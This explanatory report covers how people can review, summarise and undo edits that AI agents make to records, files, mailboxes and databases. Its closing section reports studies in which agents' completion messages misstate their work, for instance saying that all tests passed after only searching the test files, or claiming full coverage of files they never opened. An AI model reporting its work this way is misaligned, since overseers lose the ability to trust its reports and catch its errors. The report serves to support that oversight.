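Complaints about other products show why both names are useful. In *How to find AI agent updated history*, divyanshupa, a user of ServiceNow's software for IT and HR departments, describes building an agent that updates employees' medical policies. The update worked, but the history attributed it to an unfamiliar identifier that changed with every run. Another user, in *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it instead*, complained that the log showed "AI" instead of the name of the person who had made the request. According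 to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, an agent uses the requesting user's identity by default but can use a dedicated AI account instead, so the name in the log can depend on a setting that most employees never see.

An "on behalf of" label can also be lost. SAP's *Job History / Comp History time stamp does not show proxy user* reports that when someone makes a change for a colleague in SAP's personnel system, the label disappears from the job history if the change triggers a workflow (an automatic series of steps, such as an approval). An agent's edits to sensitive personnel data are likely to need approval, so a company should test whether the label remains.

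In larger tasks, one agent can hand work to another. Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view* (2026) describes a column that the data company added to its access log in August. The column lists every agent involved, from the one that accessed the data to the one at the top of the chain, and is empty if no agent was involved. However, it gives no name or identifier for agents from outside Snowflake.

### What the entry leaves out

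Even with the right names, an entry doesn't show why the value changed. Salesforce's *StandardObjectName History* lists the record, the field, its data type and the old and new values, but has no place for a reason or an instruction. Marta Klein's instruction is in her chat with the agent, usually in another program. A colleague who sees "15 days" become "30 days" can't tell that she meant another company. A written reason might not help either, since an agent that has confused two customers would probably give a plausible reason for changing the wrong one's record.

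The entries also don't show which edits belong to the same task. Grouping them by account and time is unreliable because an agent can make many edits in a second, and one account may be used for several people's requests at once. Salesforce's times are precise only to the second, and it doesn't guarantee the order of two changes to the same field within that second. Workday has a report that filters changes by account, task and type of record, but its *Reference* page on such reports uses "task" to mean a kind of operation, such as resetting passwords, not one employee's request.

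Automation causes further gaps. Business systems often have rules that change one record when another changes. If a new payment term moves the reminder date on an invoice, the customer's history contains the first change and the invoice's history the second, but nothing connects them. Salesforce may not log the second change at all. According to its security guide, the field history omits changes that an automation makes to a type of record the current user isn't allowed to edit. So an agent with narrow permissions, which are otherwise a sensible precaution, could set off changes that leave no entry.

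A change in Workday can have a future effective date. If an agent enters a new job title in December that starts in January, the employee's page may still show the old title. An HR officer who checks the page after the agent finishes could easily conclude that the agent did nothing.

### Grouping the log by task

Suppose an HR officer at the cleaning company, Leila Sommer, tells an agent: "Ana Costa becomes team leader in Kiel on 1 January. Please update her record." The agent assumes that team leaders work full time and raises her hours as well. This is the log for those few seconds:

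| Time | Record | Field | Old value | New value | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Ana Costa | Job title | Cleaner | Team leader | HR agent |
| 09:14:02 | Ivo Brandt | Manager | J. Weber | M. Klein | HR agent |
| 09:14:03 | Ana Costa | Location | Bremen | Kiel | HR agent |
| 09:14:03 | Ana Costa | Weekly hours | 30 | 40 | HR agent |
| 09:14:04 | Tomas Reuter | Phone | 0421 555 0138 | 0421 555 0183 | Tomas Reuter |
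| 09:14:05 | Payroll 2081 | Monthly pay | €1,950 | €2,600 | System |
| 09:14:05 | Leave 2081 | Days for 2027 | 22.5 | 30 | System |

Every entry is correct, but Sommer would have to know that Ivo Brandt's new manager comes from someone else's request and that 2081 is Ana Costa's personnel number. A task identifier would sort this out. The agent's software would create a number when the instruction arrives and attach it to every edit. The business system would store the number in the history and copy it to any change that its automations make as a result. It could then show her this:

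```
TASK 4417                              3 December, 09:14
Requested by: Leila Sommer       Carried out by: HR agent
"Ana Costa becomes team leader in Kiel on 1 January.
Please update her record."
```

ANA COSTA, from 1 January
  Job title        Cleaner -> Team leader          [Undo]
  Location         Bremen -> Kiel                  [Undo]
  Weekly hours     30 -> 40                        [Undo]
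     Automatic results of this change:
     Monthly pay        EUR 1,950 -> EUR 2,600
     Holiday in 2027    22.5 -> 30 days

[Undo whole task]
```

With the instruction directly above the edits, it is much easier to see that nobody mentioned working hours. The indented lines also show that the mistake would cost the company €7,800 a year in pay. In the Harbour Dental case, the same view would put the name "Harbour Dental Supplies" under an instruction about Harbour Dental. (A task that changes hundreds of records would need a summary as well.)

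The agent's own user account distinguishes its edits from everyone else's, and the identifier then shows whether an edit belongs to Sommer's request or the one about Ivo Brandt. If the business system has no field for such a number, the agent's software can keep its own list of the edits it sends, grouped by task. That list would contain the change to 40 hours but not the effects on pay and holiday, since the agent didn't make those changes itself.

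CluedIn makes software that combines a company's scattered data into one master record per customer or product. Its *View and revert changes made by AI agent* describes a tab on each agent job that lists every record the job modified. The user can open a record to see its values before and after the change, and can revert that record or the whole job. The record's own history also includes the names of the agent and the job, so someone who notices a suspicious value can find the job that changed it.

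An agent's edits are harder to undo than to list. HubSpot's *Restore CRM changes* describes a tool that reverses changes from the last 14 days after showing the current and earlier values. An administrator can choose to reverse changes from manual edits, an import, a connected app or a workflow, but not from HubSpot's own agents. The "Restore" button in a record's history appears only for manual edits, imports and workflows. Someone who wants to reverse a HubSpot agent's edits may therefore have to export the old values and import them again.

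When a user reverses a workflow's changes, HubSpot does not reverse what other workflows did as a result. An "Undo whole task" button that worked this way would set Ana Costa's hours back to 30 but leave her pay at €2,600. The display should therefore show which automatic results the button will reverse and which ones someone has to correct by hand.

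## Which changes does the ordinary view of a file or mailbox not show?

An agent can give anyone on the internet access to a confidential budget without changing any cells. Tracked changes, coloured cells and cell histories would not show this, because the list of people who can open a file isn't part of its contents. This is a hidden change, one that affects something the normal view does not display. Another is a new rule that deletes incoming mail.

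People make such mistakes without AI too. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, sorted 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures by cause. Twelve involved hidden or embedded data, eight of them from 2020 to 2026. The collection favours severe cases that reached the press, so it can't show how common these failures are. In the worst one, an official at the UK's Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet with the details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to the UK. Thorne and Collins say the details were in hidden rows, while BBC News' *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak* reports a hidden tab. Ministry staff had already been warned not to share files with hidden tabs.

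### Where to look, and what an earlier version restores

| What changes | Example | Where the user has to look | Does restoring an earlier version reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing permissions and link scope | A budget for two people now opens for anyone with the link | The file's sharing or "Manage access" panel | No |
| Author and other metadata | A proposal copied from an old one still has another customer's name as its title | File > Info in Word or Excel | Yes, if the file itself contains the entry |
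| Hidden rows, columns and sheets | A hidden sheet of salaries becomes visible | Gaps in the row numbers or column letters; "Unhide" on the sheet tabs | Yes |
| Named ranges, validation rules and macros | The name "TaxRate" now refers to last year's rate | Name Manager, Data Validation and the list of macros, each in a different menu | Yes |
| Mail forwarding and deletion rules | Emails with "invoice" in the subject skip the inbox | Rules or filters, and forwarding, in the mail settings | No, a mailbox has no earlier version |
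| Delegates and calendar visibility | Colleagues can read the titles of private appointments | Account settings and the calendar's sharing settings | No |

Version history keeps copies of the file, so restoring an earlier copy brings back its hidden sheets, names and macros. No copy contains the list of people with access, which the storage service keeps, or the mail rules, which the mail system keeps.

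Undo helps even less, because it works only in the program where the edit took place, and normally only while the file is open. If an agent edits a workbook from outside Excel, Excel's Undo button cannot reverse the edit.

### Sharing permissions

Google's *Changes and revisions overview* describes a revision as a version of a file that reflects a change to its contents, "not metadata". If the manager restores yesterday's budget, she gets yesterday's figures, but anyone with the link can still open the file. According to Google's *Check activity & file versions*, Drive lists sharing and unsharing in an activity panel, along with edits, moves and new names. The panel is separate from the version history, so someone who checks only the history will miss the sharing change.

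Microsoft also separates a file's version history from its access settings. Microsoft's *Version history overview* describes how users can view and restore earlier versions and see who changed a file. To check or change who has access, they have to open the Manage Access panel.

A link doesn't show who can use it. In OneDrive, each file now has a single link, which Microsoft calls a "hero link", and users can widen its permissions, for example to the whole organisation, without changing the link. A link that the manager emailed to one colleague in March could therefore work for the entire company in April, and the email would look the same.

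People may also have access to a file because they belong to the Microsoft site where it is kept. An agent that moves the file to another site can change who can read it without editing the file's own sharing list.

Some products limit the risk, such as Copilot in OneDrive, which does not grant new access to files, according to Microsoft's *Improved capabilities for files with Copilot in OneDrive Web*. But an agent that works through the user's own login in a browser can usually click the same sharing buttons as the user. It may also be able to turn off version history, because anyone with permission to manage lists can switch versioning on or off for a whole library, according to Microsoft's *How versioning works in lists and libraries*.

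### The Barclays and Lehman contracts

In September 2008, Barclays Capital agreed to buy parts of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that had just gone bankrupt. Barclays had to give the bankruptcy court a list of the Lehman contracts it was taking over. IT World Canada reports that Barclays' law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, received the list at 7:48 pm on 18 September as an Excel workbook with almost 1,000 rows and more than 24,000 cells. The firm had to reformat the workbook and convert it to a PDF for the court's website before midnight, and it sent the PDF at 11:37 pm.

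The workbook also contained 179 contracts that Barclays did not want, in hidden rows marked "N" in one column. A first-year lawyer who didn't know about the hidden rows found the spacing uneven and resized every row. Excel treats a hidden row as one with no height, so resizing the rows revealed the contracts. The lawyer also removed several columns that the final document did not need, apparently including the one with the "N" marks. Not Just Numbers' *A salutory Excel lesson from Barclays and Lehman Brothers* (2008) reprints part of the lawyer's sworn statement, which describes the exposed rows as appearing "without the original designations".

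Either step alone would probably have done little harm. A reader could have seen the "N" beside each unwanted contract if the lawyer had kept the column, and the PDF would have left out those rows if they had stayed hidden. Together, the two steps put 179 excluded contracts on the list, and nobody noticed until 1 October, after the sale had closed on 22 September. According to Finextra's *Excel error leaves Barclays with unwanted Lehman assets*, Barclays then posted a revised list, and the law firm asked the court to "correct the record".

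Comparing the contents of the two files would not necessarily have helped. Here is a simplified version with three contracts:

| Contract in the workbook | Mark | Row | Contract in the PDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | Visible | A |
| B | N | Hidden | B |
| C | | Visible | C |

A program that looks up each visible PDF entry in the workbook will find A, B and C, all with the right wording. If it also looks for missing content, it will report the deleted columns, but the lawyer meant to delete those. The important difference is that row B went from hidden to visible, and no cell records that. No cell contains the word "included" either. Contract B counts as included because it is on the list with no mark beside it.

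The check would have worked if the program had compared the list of contracts on the screen before with the list on the page afterwards. The first list has two contracts and the second has three. In the real case, counting alone would have revealed 179 extra contracts.

Thorne and Collins recommend sharing a PDF or a CSV file (plain text with commas between the values) instead of the original workbook, so that the recipient gets only what is visible. That would have prevented some of the leaks they describe, but the Barclays PDF was wrong even though it matched what was visible. A CSV file can also reveal hidden data, because Excel writes hidden rows into it as ordinary lines. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, suggests converting to CSV to bring hidden information into view before release, but somebody still has to read the result.

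### Other things a file can contain

Some hidden data is a by-product of normal work. A PivotTable can keep a copy of all the data it summarises. If an agent uses one to calculate average pay by department and then deletes the sheet of salaries, the copy may still contain everyone's pay. According to Thorne and Collins, Blackpool Teaching Hospitals published spreadsheets with such copies in 2016, exposing the personal data of thousands of staff for ten months, and paid a £185,000 penalty. A less serious problem occurs when an agent filters a sheet to find unpaid invoices and leaves the filter on. The user might see 40 invoices and assume the other 260 are gone.

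Named ranges can change a calculation without changing any formula. In `=Price*TaxRate`, the name "TaxRate" stands for a cell that contains the rate. If the agent points the name at the cell below, which has last year's rate, the formula reads the same but gives a different result, and a list of edited formulas would be empty. Changes to validation rules, which limit what people can type into a cell, may have no visible effect for months. If the agent removes a rule that allows only 15 or 30 days as a payment term, nothing happens until someone types 300. A macro, a small program inside the workbook, may do nothing until someone runs it or opens the file.

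Microsoft's Document Inspector searches Office files for hidden content and metadata. ICO's *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is ‘hidden’* (2025) recommends the tool but warns that it can't detect text in the same colour as the background, or charts in hidden columns. ICO's *Checklist* adds the cruder test of whether the file is larger than its visible contents would suggest. These checks show what is in a file now, but not what the agent changed. If the agent adds a hidden sheet to a workbook that already had three, a user who learns that there are four may not realise that one is new.

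### Mail rules, delegates and calendars

A mail rule is an instruction that the mail system applies to each message as it arrives. Security staff treat unexpected rules as a warning sign because criminals who break into a mailbox often create them. According to Microsoft, some of these rules forward mail to an outside account, while others delete messages or move them to a folder that people rarely open, such as RSS Feeds. A rule may also mark messages as read, or apply only to messages containing words like "invoice" or "phish".

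A forwarding rule sends the attacker copies of the victim's mail, and a deletion rule hides replies and security warnings from the victim. Microsoft's *Alert classification for suspicious inbox forwarding rules* describes malicious rules as very common in business email compromise, fraud in which criminals misuse a work email account. MXGuardian's *Checking for Suspicious Inbox Rules and Forwarding Settings in Microsoft 365* notes that the rules remain after a password reset. So a rule that nobody remembers creating may be evidence of a break-in and may still be sending mail to the attacker.

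An agent could create almost the same rule for an innocent reason. Suppose Marta Klein, the manager at the cleaning company, asks it to keep routine invoices out of her inbox. The agent sets up a rule that moves every email with "invoice" in the subject to another folder and marks it as read. The inbox looks just as she wanted. In January, Harbour Dental sends an email with the subject "Mistake in your invoice", and she never sees it. Deleting the rule won't return the messages it has already moved, and if a rule has forwarded mail outside the company, she can't get those copies back.

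Adding a delegate doesn't change how the inbox looks either, and sharing more calendar details doesn't change how the calendar looks to its owner. If colleagues could previously see only that Klein was busy on Thursday at 15:00, and the agent switches her calendar to full details, they can now read "Redundancy talk, J. Weber". Colleagues who read the entry will still know about it after the setting is switched back.

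### Turning settings into a sentence

Users can't be expected to look through all these menus after every task. Software can do it for them by saving a snapshot, a list of the settings at one moment, before the agent starts, and comparing it with a second snapshot at the end. For a shared budget, the two might look like this:

```
BEFORE                      AFTER
Marta Klein   owner         Marta Klein   owner
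Jonas Weber   editor        Jonas Weber   editor
                            Anyone        viewer, needs link
```

The only difference is one added permission. Google's *PermissionChange*, a reference page for developers, describes a permission change in the same way, as a list of added permissions and a list of removed ones. Each permission has a role, such as viewer or editor, and applies to a user, a group, a domain or "anyone", which includes people who haven't logged in. Another setting determines whether people can find the file without a link. Software can translate each part into ordinary words and put them together:

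> Anyone with the link can now open "Budget 2027". Before, only you and Jonas Weber could.

The second sentence comes from the first snapshot and helps the user judge how far the access has widened. The software also has to read the two lists together. If the agent changes Weber from editor to viewer, the lists contain one removed and one added permission. Reporting these in separate sentences would suggest that Weber had both lost and gained access. A better version is "Jonas Weber can still open the budget but can no longer edit it."

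The same method works for other settings. The invoice rule becomes "From now on, emails with 'invoice' in the subject will skip your inbox and be marked as read", and the changed name becomes "'TaxRate' now refers to 19% instead of 21%."

A snapshot has to cover everything that can give someone access, including groups, folders and sites. It also doesn't show who made a change, so if a colleague shares the budget while the agent is working, the agent could look responsible. Comparing two snapshots also misses any change made and reversed between them. If the agent opens the budget to everyone for ten minutes and then restores the old settings, the two snapshots are identical, though a stranger may have downloaded a copy.

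A log of changes can fill these gaps, but software has to read it while the agent is working. Google's user change log for Drive keeps only the latest entry for each file, so if the agent shares a file and then edits it, the entry for the sharing is gone. Check Point's *Required Permissions* describes a security product that saves the state of a company's Google Drive, including groups, files and permissions, and then follows changes through notifications from Google. If the notifications fail, it checks for changes every minute.

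### Which hidden changes deserve an alert?

An alert interrupts the user, so it should be reserved for changes that do more harm the longer they go unnoticed, such as giving outsiders access to a file. Forwarding mail to an outside address, adding a delegate and creating a rule that deletes mail also warrant alerts, because they affect every later message. So does turning off version history, because it makes the agent's later mistakes harder to find and reverse.

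Many other hidden changes don't need to be reported. For example, Word and Excel update the time of the last edit whenever someone saves a file, and if the agent inserts a row, Excel adjusts the named ranges below it so that they still refer to the same values. But if a name now refers to a different value, that change should appear near the top of the list, with the main results it affected.

Even rules that look dangerous are often harmless. In an older post about its security software, Microsoft reported more than 3,000 alerts about suspicious rules each month and said that people with several mailboxes often forward work email to a private account. A company's security team can investigate such alerts, but an ordinary user will soon start dismissing them. An agent's software has an advantage because it can compare each change with the user's request. If Klein asked the agent to share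 the budget with Weber, Weber's new access can go in the normal list. If the agent instead opened the budget to anyone with the link, Klein should get an alert, because that access is much wider than she requested. A request to "share it with the team" is harder to check because the software must also identify the team's members.

The best time to alert someone to metadata or hidden sheets is usually just before the file leaves the company. A hidden sheet of salaries may be normal in an internal budget, but if Klein attaches it to an email to Harbour Dental, she needs to know before she presses Send. The alert should name the sheet and describe its contents. General warnings have a poor record. The ICO told public authorities in November 2023 to stop releasing original spreadsheets in response to information requests, but Thorne and Collins list several later leaks, including a council spreadsheet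 whose hidden worksheets exposed the personal details of 625 people. A specific alert would probably work better, provided it doesn't appear for every attachment. For example, a hidden sheet that only supplies the options for a drop-down menu rarely needs one.

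## How can hundreds of edits be summarised without hiding the bad ones?

A bulk edit is one instruction that changes many records, files or messages. Suppose Marta Klein, the manager at the cleaning company, asks an agent to convert the phone numbers in the customer database to international format so that she can call customers from her computer. The agent reports "400 records updated". In 397 of them, it replaced the leading 0 with Germany's country code, so "0421 5550138" became "+49 421 5550138". The other three numbers ended in an extension, which the agent dropped, so "0421 5550119-12" became "+49 421 5550119".

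The count is accurate, but it would be the same if the agent had damaged all 400 numbers. A full list of old and new values would include the three errors, and database software offers roughly this. *Git4Data* (2026), for example, describes a version-control system for databases that agents edit. The system compares two snapshots of a table and outputs the rows that differ. At three seconds a record, Klein would need 20 minutes to read such a list, and almost every line would look right.

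People are not very reliable at checking hundreds of edits by eye. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a paper on clinical trials of a drug against intestinal worms, recommends typing data in twice and comparing the results, because this reduces errors far more than checking by eye. Asking Klein to confirm each edit would not help much either. Miller and Marshall, in *Cluster-Based Find and Replace* (2004), point out that when most answers are "yes", bored users start pressing "yes" without thinking. Replacing everything at once is also risky. Miller and Marshall cite a newspaper article that contained the word "eLabourated", apparently because someone had changed every "labor" to "Labour".

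### Checking a sample

Klein could check 20 records at random, which leaves 380 unchecked. She misses all three damaged numbers only if all three are among those 380. The chance of that is:

```
380/400 × 379/399 × 378/398 ≈ 0.857
```

The first fraction is the chance that one damaged record is among the unchecked ones. That uses up one of the 380 places, so the next fraction has 379 places out of 399 remaining records, and the last has 378 out of 398. In general, for N records and a sample of n:

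```
P(miss all 3) = (N−n)/N × (N−n−1)/(N−1) × (N−n−2)/(N−2)
```

If the agent damaged three of the 400 numbers, a sample of 20 misses all three about 86% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, Klein has to check 253 numbers, and to have the same chance of seeing all three, 394. Sampling works much better when errors are common. If the agent had damaged 40 of the 400 numbers, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time.

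Previews of imports and mail merges are usually small samples too. An import screen often shows the first few rows, and Word's mail merge shows one letter at a time. A preview of the first ten records would miss all three damaged numbers 93% of the time, assuming they are equally likely to be anywhere in the list.

### Grouping edits by transformation

Software can do better because it can read all 400 edits and sort them by what the agent did. Jin, Cafarella and colleagues (2018), in *CLX*, describe a data-cleaning tool that sorts phone numbers by format. It keeps the punctuation and replaces each run of digits with its length, so "0421 5550138" becomes "4 digits, space, 7 digits". Applied to Klein's customers, this gives four groups:

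| Old format | Example of old number | New number | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits, space, 7 digits | 0421 5550138 | +49 421 5550138 | 262 |
| 4 digits, slash, 7 digits | 0421/5550164 | +49 421 5550164 | 97 |
| 4 digits in brackets, space, 7 digits | (0421) 5550127 | +49 421 5550127 | 38 |
| 4 digits, space, 7 digits, hyphen, 2 digits | 0421 5550119-12 | +49 421 5550119 | 3 |

Klein now has four examples to look at instead of 400 records, and the last one shows what went wrong with all three damaged numbers. The preview has to group the changes by the old format as well as the new one, because all the new numbers have the same format and grouping by that alone would put the damaged numbers with the rest.

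Checking formats doesn't catch every error, however. If the agent typed the new numbers itself instead of running a program, it might have turned "0421 5550146" into "+49 421 5550164", which has the expected format but swaps the last two digits. To catch this, the software can work out the rule that most edits in a group follow, apply it to every old number, and compare the results with what the agent wrote. Any record that doesn't match goes on a separate list of exceptions, like the typed price among the wholesaler's 500 lookup formulas. The main groups then contain only edits that follow their rule exactly, so one example represents the rest.

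The software can also merge groups that differ only in punctuation. In the first three rows of the table, the leading 0 becomes +49 and the other digits stay the same, so Klein needs to see only two groups. It is difficult to decide how much to merge. If the software separates phone numbers by length, customers in Hamburg, whose area code is 040, form their own group unnecessarily. If it ignores length, a number with a missing digit could end up in a large group of good ones. Miller and Marshall faced the same problem in text editing and chose small groups, because a user can safely accept or reject a whole group only if its edits are all right or all wrong.

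### Totals and order

Grouping the edits shows what the agent changed but not what it missed, so the display also needs counts that add up to the total number of records. For a database of 430 customers, these might be 400 changed, 26 skipped and 4 failed. If the display reports only 400 changed and 10 skipped, 20 records are missing from the count and somebody should ask why.

The total of 430 should come from the database, not the agent. An agent that read only the first page of search results could report that it had converted every number it found, and its own totals would match. The software should also compare the lists of records, since an agent that skipped one customer and changed another by mistake would still have the right total. Finally, it should count the changes to other fields, which should be zero in this case.

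Summaries normally put large groups first, but here the group of three matters most. Two recent systems for checking data that AI has extracted from documents prioritise review differently. *Plant Memory* (2026), which covers factory maintenance records, shows reviewers the lowest-confidence facts first and lets them approve facts above a confidence threshold in bulk. *BatteryLake* (2026), which covers battery test data, varies the threshold by field, so people almost always review a battery's chemistry and capacity, while the software accepts descriptive details more readily.

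Ordering by consequence seems safer for unwanted changes, because an agent that didn't realise an extension mattered may be quite confident about dropping it. For Klein's phone numbers, a simple rule is to start with edits that lost information. The display might look like this:

```
PHONE NUMBERS TO INTERNATIONAL FORMAT
430 customers: 400 changed, 26 skipped, 4 failed
Other fields changed: 0

CHECK FIRST: 3 numbers lost their last two digits
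  Hansa Optics      0421 5550119-12 -> +49 421 5550119
  Hotel Nordlicht   0421 5550175-08 -> +49 421 5550175
  Kiel Print Shop   0431 5550122-40 -> +49 431 5550122

[Undo these 3]

397 numbers: 0 replaced with +49, other digits unchanged
  Example:          0421 5550138 -> +49 421 5550138
                           [Show all] [Undo these 397]

SKIPPED: 20 already in this format, 6 blank     [Show]
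FAILED: 4 locked records            [Show] [Try again]
```

### Evidence from user studies

Jin and colleagues compared their tool, CLX, with Flash Fill, an Excel feature that works out a conversion from the user's examples. In a task very close to Klein's, nine computer science students converted phone numbers from a list of restaurants. When the list grew from 10 numbers in two formats to 300 in six, the time participants spent checking grew by a factor of 1.3 with CLX and 11.4 with Flash Fill. With Flash Fill, they had to look through the whole list for the few numbers that were still wrong, which got harder as fewer of them were left.

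The difference is large, but the data suited the method because there were 30 times as many numbers but only three times as many formats. On another task, with ten varied addresses, participants took about 40% longer with CLX. Participants already knew how to write text patterns, which most office workers don't. The researchers measured how long participants spent checking, not how many wrong numbers participants overlooked.

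Miller and Marshall measured errors in find-and-replace. Sixteen people with word-processing experience made replacements in four documents, half of them with an ordinary find-and-replace window and half with one that grouped similar matches. Anyone who made a mistake had to keep working until the result was right. In an exam calendar, participants had to change "M" to "Monday" in the dates but leave people's initials alone. The search found 97 matches, which the software sorted into 11 groups. With grouping, the median time fell from 8:29 minutes to 2:58, and the share of first attempts with an error fell from 71% to 13%.

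Grouping slowed participants down when they had to replace question marks with the right kind of quotation mark or apostrophe. The median time rose from 4:27 to 10:05 minutes because they had to read the surrounding sentence, and the grouped list didn't show enough of it. There were no significant differences on the other two documents. Grouping therefore seems to help when users can judge an edit on its own, as with a lost extension, and can slow them down when they need context.

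In *COLDECO*, Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023) tested a display that shows one row per group in Excel. For example, if a program extracts people's initials but leaves the cell blank for anyone without a middle name, the tool puts the blank rows in their own group and shows one of them, with a count of the others. Twenty-four participants had up to seven minutes per task to decide whether a generated column was correct. On two tasks, the program had a bug that affected only a few rows. Participants were right in 20 of the 48 attempts at these tasks, wrong in 12, and ran out of time in 16. On the two tasks with correct columns, they were right in 43 of 48 attempts.

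This is a poor result for the situation that matters most here, though the tasks with bugs were also more complicated. Everyone had the grouped rows, so the study can't show whether people would have done worse without them. Several participants didn't understand the groups and went back to reading the spreadsheet. They asked for an explanation of how the groups differed, and three wanted to click on a group to see more of its rows. Miller and Marshall's early testers also opened every group to check its contents, and they didn't find it helpful when groups were described by lists of technical features, such as "just before Punctuation". The best combination is probably a plain statement of the change, an example, and a button that opens the group.

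### Errors that follow the same pattern

Now suppose that none of the numbers has an extension, but three customers are in Salzburg, Austria. Klein's colleague saved their numbers the way people dial them locally, for example "0662 5550171". The agent changed this to "+49 662 5550171", although Austria's country code is +43. The old format, the new format and the rule are the same as for the German customers, so all 400 edits form one group with no exceptions. A randomly chosen example would show one of the three wrong numbers less than 1% of the time.

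To find these errors, the software needs a field besides the phone number, such as the country in the customer's address. If it groups by country as well, Klein sees "3 customers in Austria: 0 replaced with +49", which is easy to recognise as wrong. Ferdowsi and colleagues' tool groups by a text column only if the column has at most three different values, so it should separate the three Austrian customers if the only countries are Germany and Austria, but not if there are four countries. Another option, adapted from double data entry, is for an ordinary program to convert the numbers separately, using the country field, and for the display to list every record where its result differs from the agent's. Without a country field, Klein will find the error only if she knows the customers.

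Sometimes every edit in a group is wrong. Jin and colleagues give the example of a user who wants dates reordered from day, month, year to month, day, year. Their tool may only change the slashes to hyphens, because days and months both have two digits. The error is easy to miss when "03/04/2026" becomes "03-04-2026", but clear when "25/04/2026" becomes "25-04-2026", because there is no 25th month. Software should therefore choose examples that would look different under another reading of the instruction, instead of showing the first record in the group.

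### Summaries of database changes

Database researchers have tried to recover the reason for a set of changes. *Explaining Dataset Changes for Semantic Data Versioning with Explain-Da-V (Technical Report)* (2023) looks for the transformations that turn one version of a table into the next, whereas earlier tools mainly helped people explore a table's history and count its changes. *ChARLES* (He, Meliou and Fariha, 2024) describes each change as a condition and a transformation. In its example, a company changes its employees' bonuses, and the software finds that people with a PhD got the previous year's bonus plus 5% and a further $1,000, while other rules applied to people with a master's degree.

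A simpler summary is that everyone got about 6% more, which is shorter but wrong for many employees, including two whose bonus didn't change. ChARLES lets users choose between the two kinds of summary with this score:

```
Score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × interpretability
```

Accuracy measures how close the summary's predicted values are to the real ones. Interpretability is higher for summaries with round numbers, large groups, and fewer and simpler rules. Both count equally by default (α = 0.5).

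This is reasonable for an analyst who wants the overall trend, but risky for someone looking for mistakes. If an agent raised 397 cleaning fees by 3% and three by 30%, "fees rose by 3%" would be short, cover almost everything and could easily score higher than a summary that included the three. The system handles only numerical values, but even if it worked with phone numbers, it would not find the Salzburg customers, because one rule describes all 400 edits perfectly. He and colleagues presented the system as a demonstration, without a user study. A safer version would keep the short rule but list every record it doesn't reproduce exactly. The summary would then read "397 fees rose by 3%", followed by the three exceptions.

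### Undoing one group

Once Klein has found the three damaged numbers, she needs to reverse those edits and keep the other 397. Restoring yesterday's copy of the database would undo all 400, along with anything her colleagues have changed since. Software can instead restore single records, on condition that nobody has edited them in the meantime:

```
UPDATE customers
SET    phone = '0421 5550119-12'
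WHERE  id = 2207 AND phone = '+49 421 5550119'
```

The last line ensures that the command changes only customer 2207's record, and only if the phone field still contains exactly what the agent wrote. If Jonas Weber has since called Hansa Optics and corrected the number, the command changes nothing.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this kind of command on a small database. The command restored the right record and kept a later edit to a different one. If someone had since changed the same record, it kept the newer value. Restoring whole text files erased later work in all eight runs that included any. A method that compared the original, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit when the later edit was in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The tests used a few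 constructed cases with one edit at a time, so they don't show what happens when two people save at the same moment.

*EvoUndo* (2026) reports a larger test, on agents that modify their own supporting software. Restoring a full snapshot inevitably failed in all 300 cases, because it erases later changes and the test required keeping them. The more useful finding is that selective undo methods did worse when the later change was in the same part of the software as the change being undone.

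To undo only some of the edits, the software needs the old values, so it has to save them before the agent starts. *CoAgent* (2026), on agents that share a system, builds this into every tool, since an edit may destroy the information needed to reverse it. In Klein's database, a program could turn "+49 421 5550138" back into a number that starts with 0, but it could not tell from "+49 421 5550119" that the extension was 12. Without a saved copy, nobody can reverse the three edits she most wants to undo.

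Later edits can also depend on earlier ones. *Baseline* (Edwards and Petricek, 2025) gives the example of a to-do list in which each task has one responsible person, until someone changes the field to hold several. If a colleague then adds a second name, the first change can't be undone without losing that name, because the old field has no room for it. The same would happen if an agent gave Klein's customers a second phone field and Weber started filling it in. The undo button should then list the edits that would be lost and let the user decide.

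## Should a list of changes be computed by software or written by a language model?

Software can describe changes to 397 phone numbers in one line because a single rule covers them all. The edits in a revised contract usually have no rule in common, so a person or, increasingly, a language model has to write a readable summary.

A diff computed by software lists every change that the file format and the program's settings allow it to detect, but it doesn't explain what a change means or why anyone made it. A language model can write that the client now has 45 days to pay instead of 30, which a reader understands at once. But the model can also leave out a change or describe one that never happened, and the summary will read just as smoothly.

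The reliability of a model's description depends on what the model works from. The agent that did the editing can report the changes from its memory of the task. Alternatively, a model can compare the old and new versions itself, or describe a diff that software has computed.

### The agent's own report

Most agents finish a task with a message about what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the log of the agent's actions in 5,115 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message contained four claims. On average, the message referred to about one action in eleven. But the actions include opening and searching files, which few users want listed, so a message could leave out 90% of the actions and still mention every edit.

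More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its announced plan, the more its message resembled the plan instead of what it did. The correlation was 0.55 across the 2,327 sessions where the researchers could recover the plan. When the agent kept to its plan, its message tended to match its actions. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show how many individual statements were false. But some were clearly unsupported, such as one agent's report that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files.

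Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review sets of files and report how they did it. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though seeing one distinctive line counted as opening it. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 80.4% either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. The test didn't involve editing, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their edits. But a user who asks an agent to update a price in 40 documents also relies on its claim to have covered them all. Mittal and colleagues describe a user who found that an agent had missed one of 15 files it reported updating. Misreported actions made up 10.3% of the failures in their Reddit data.

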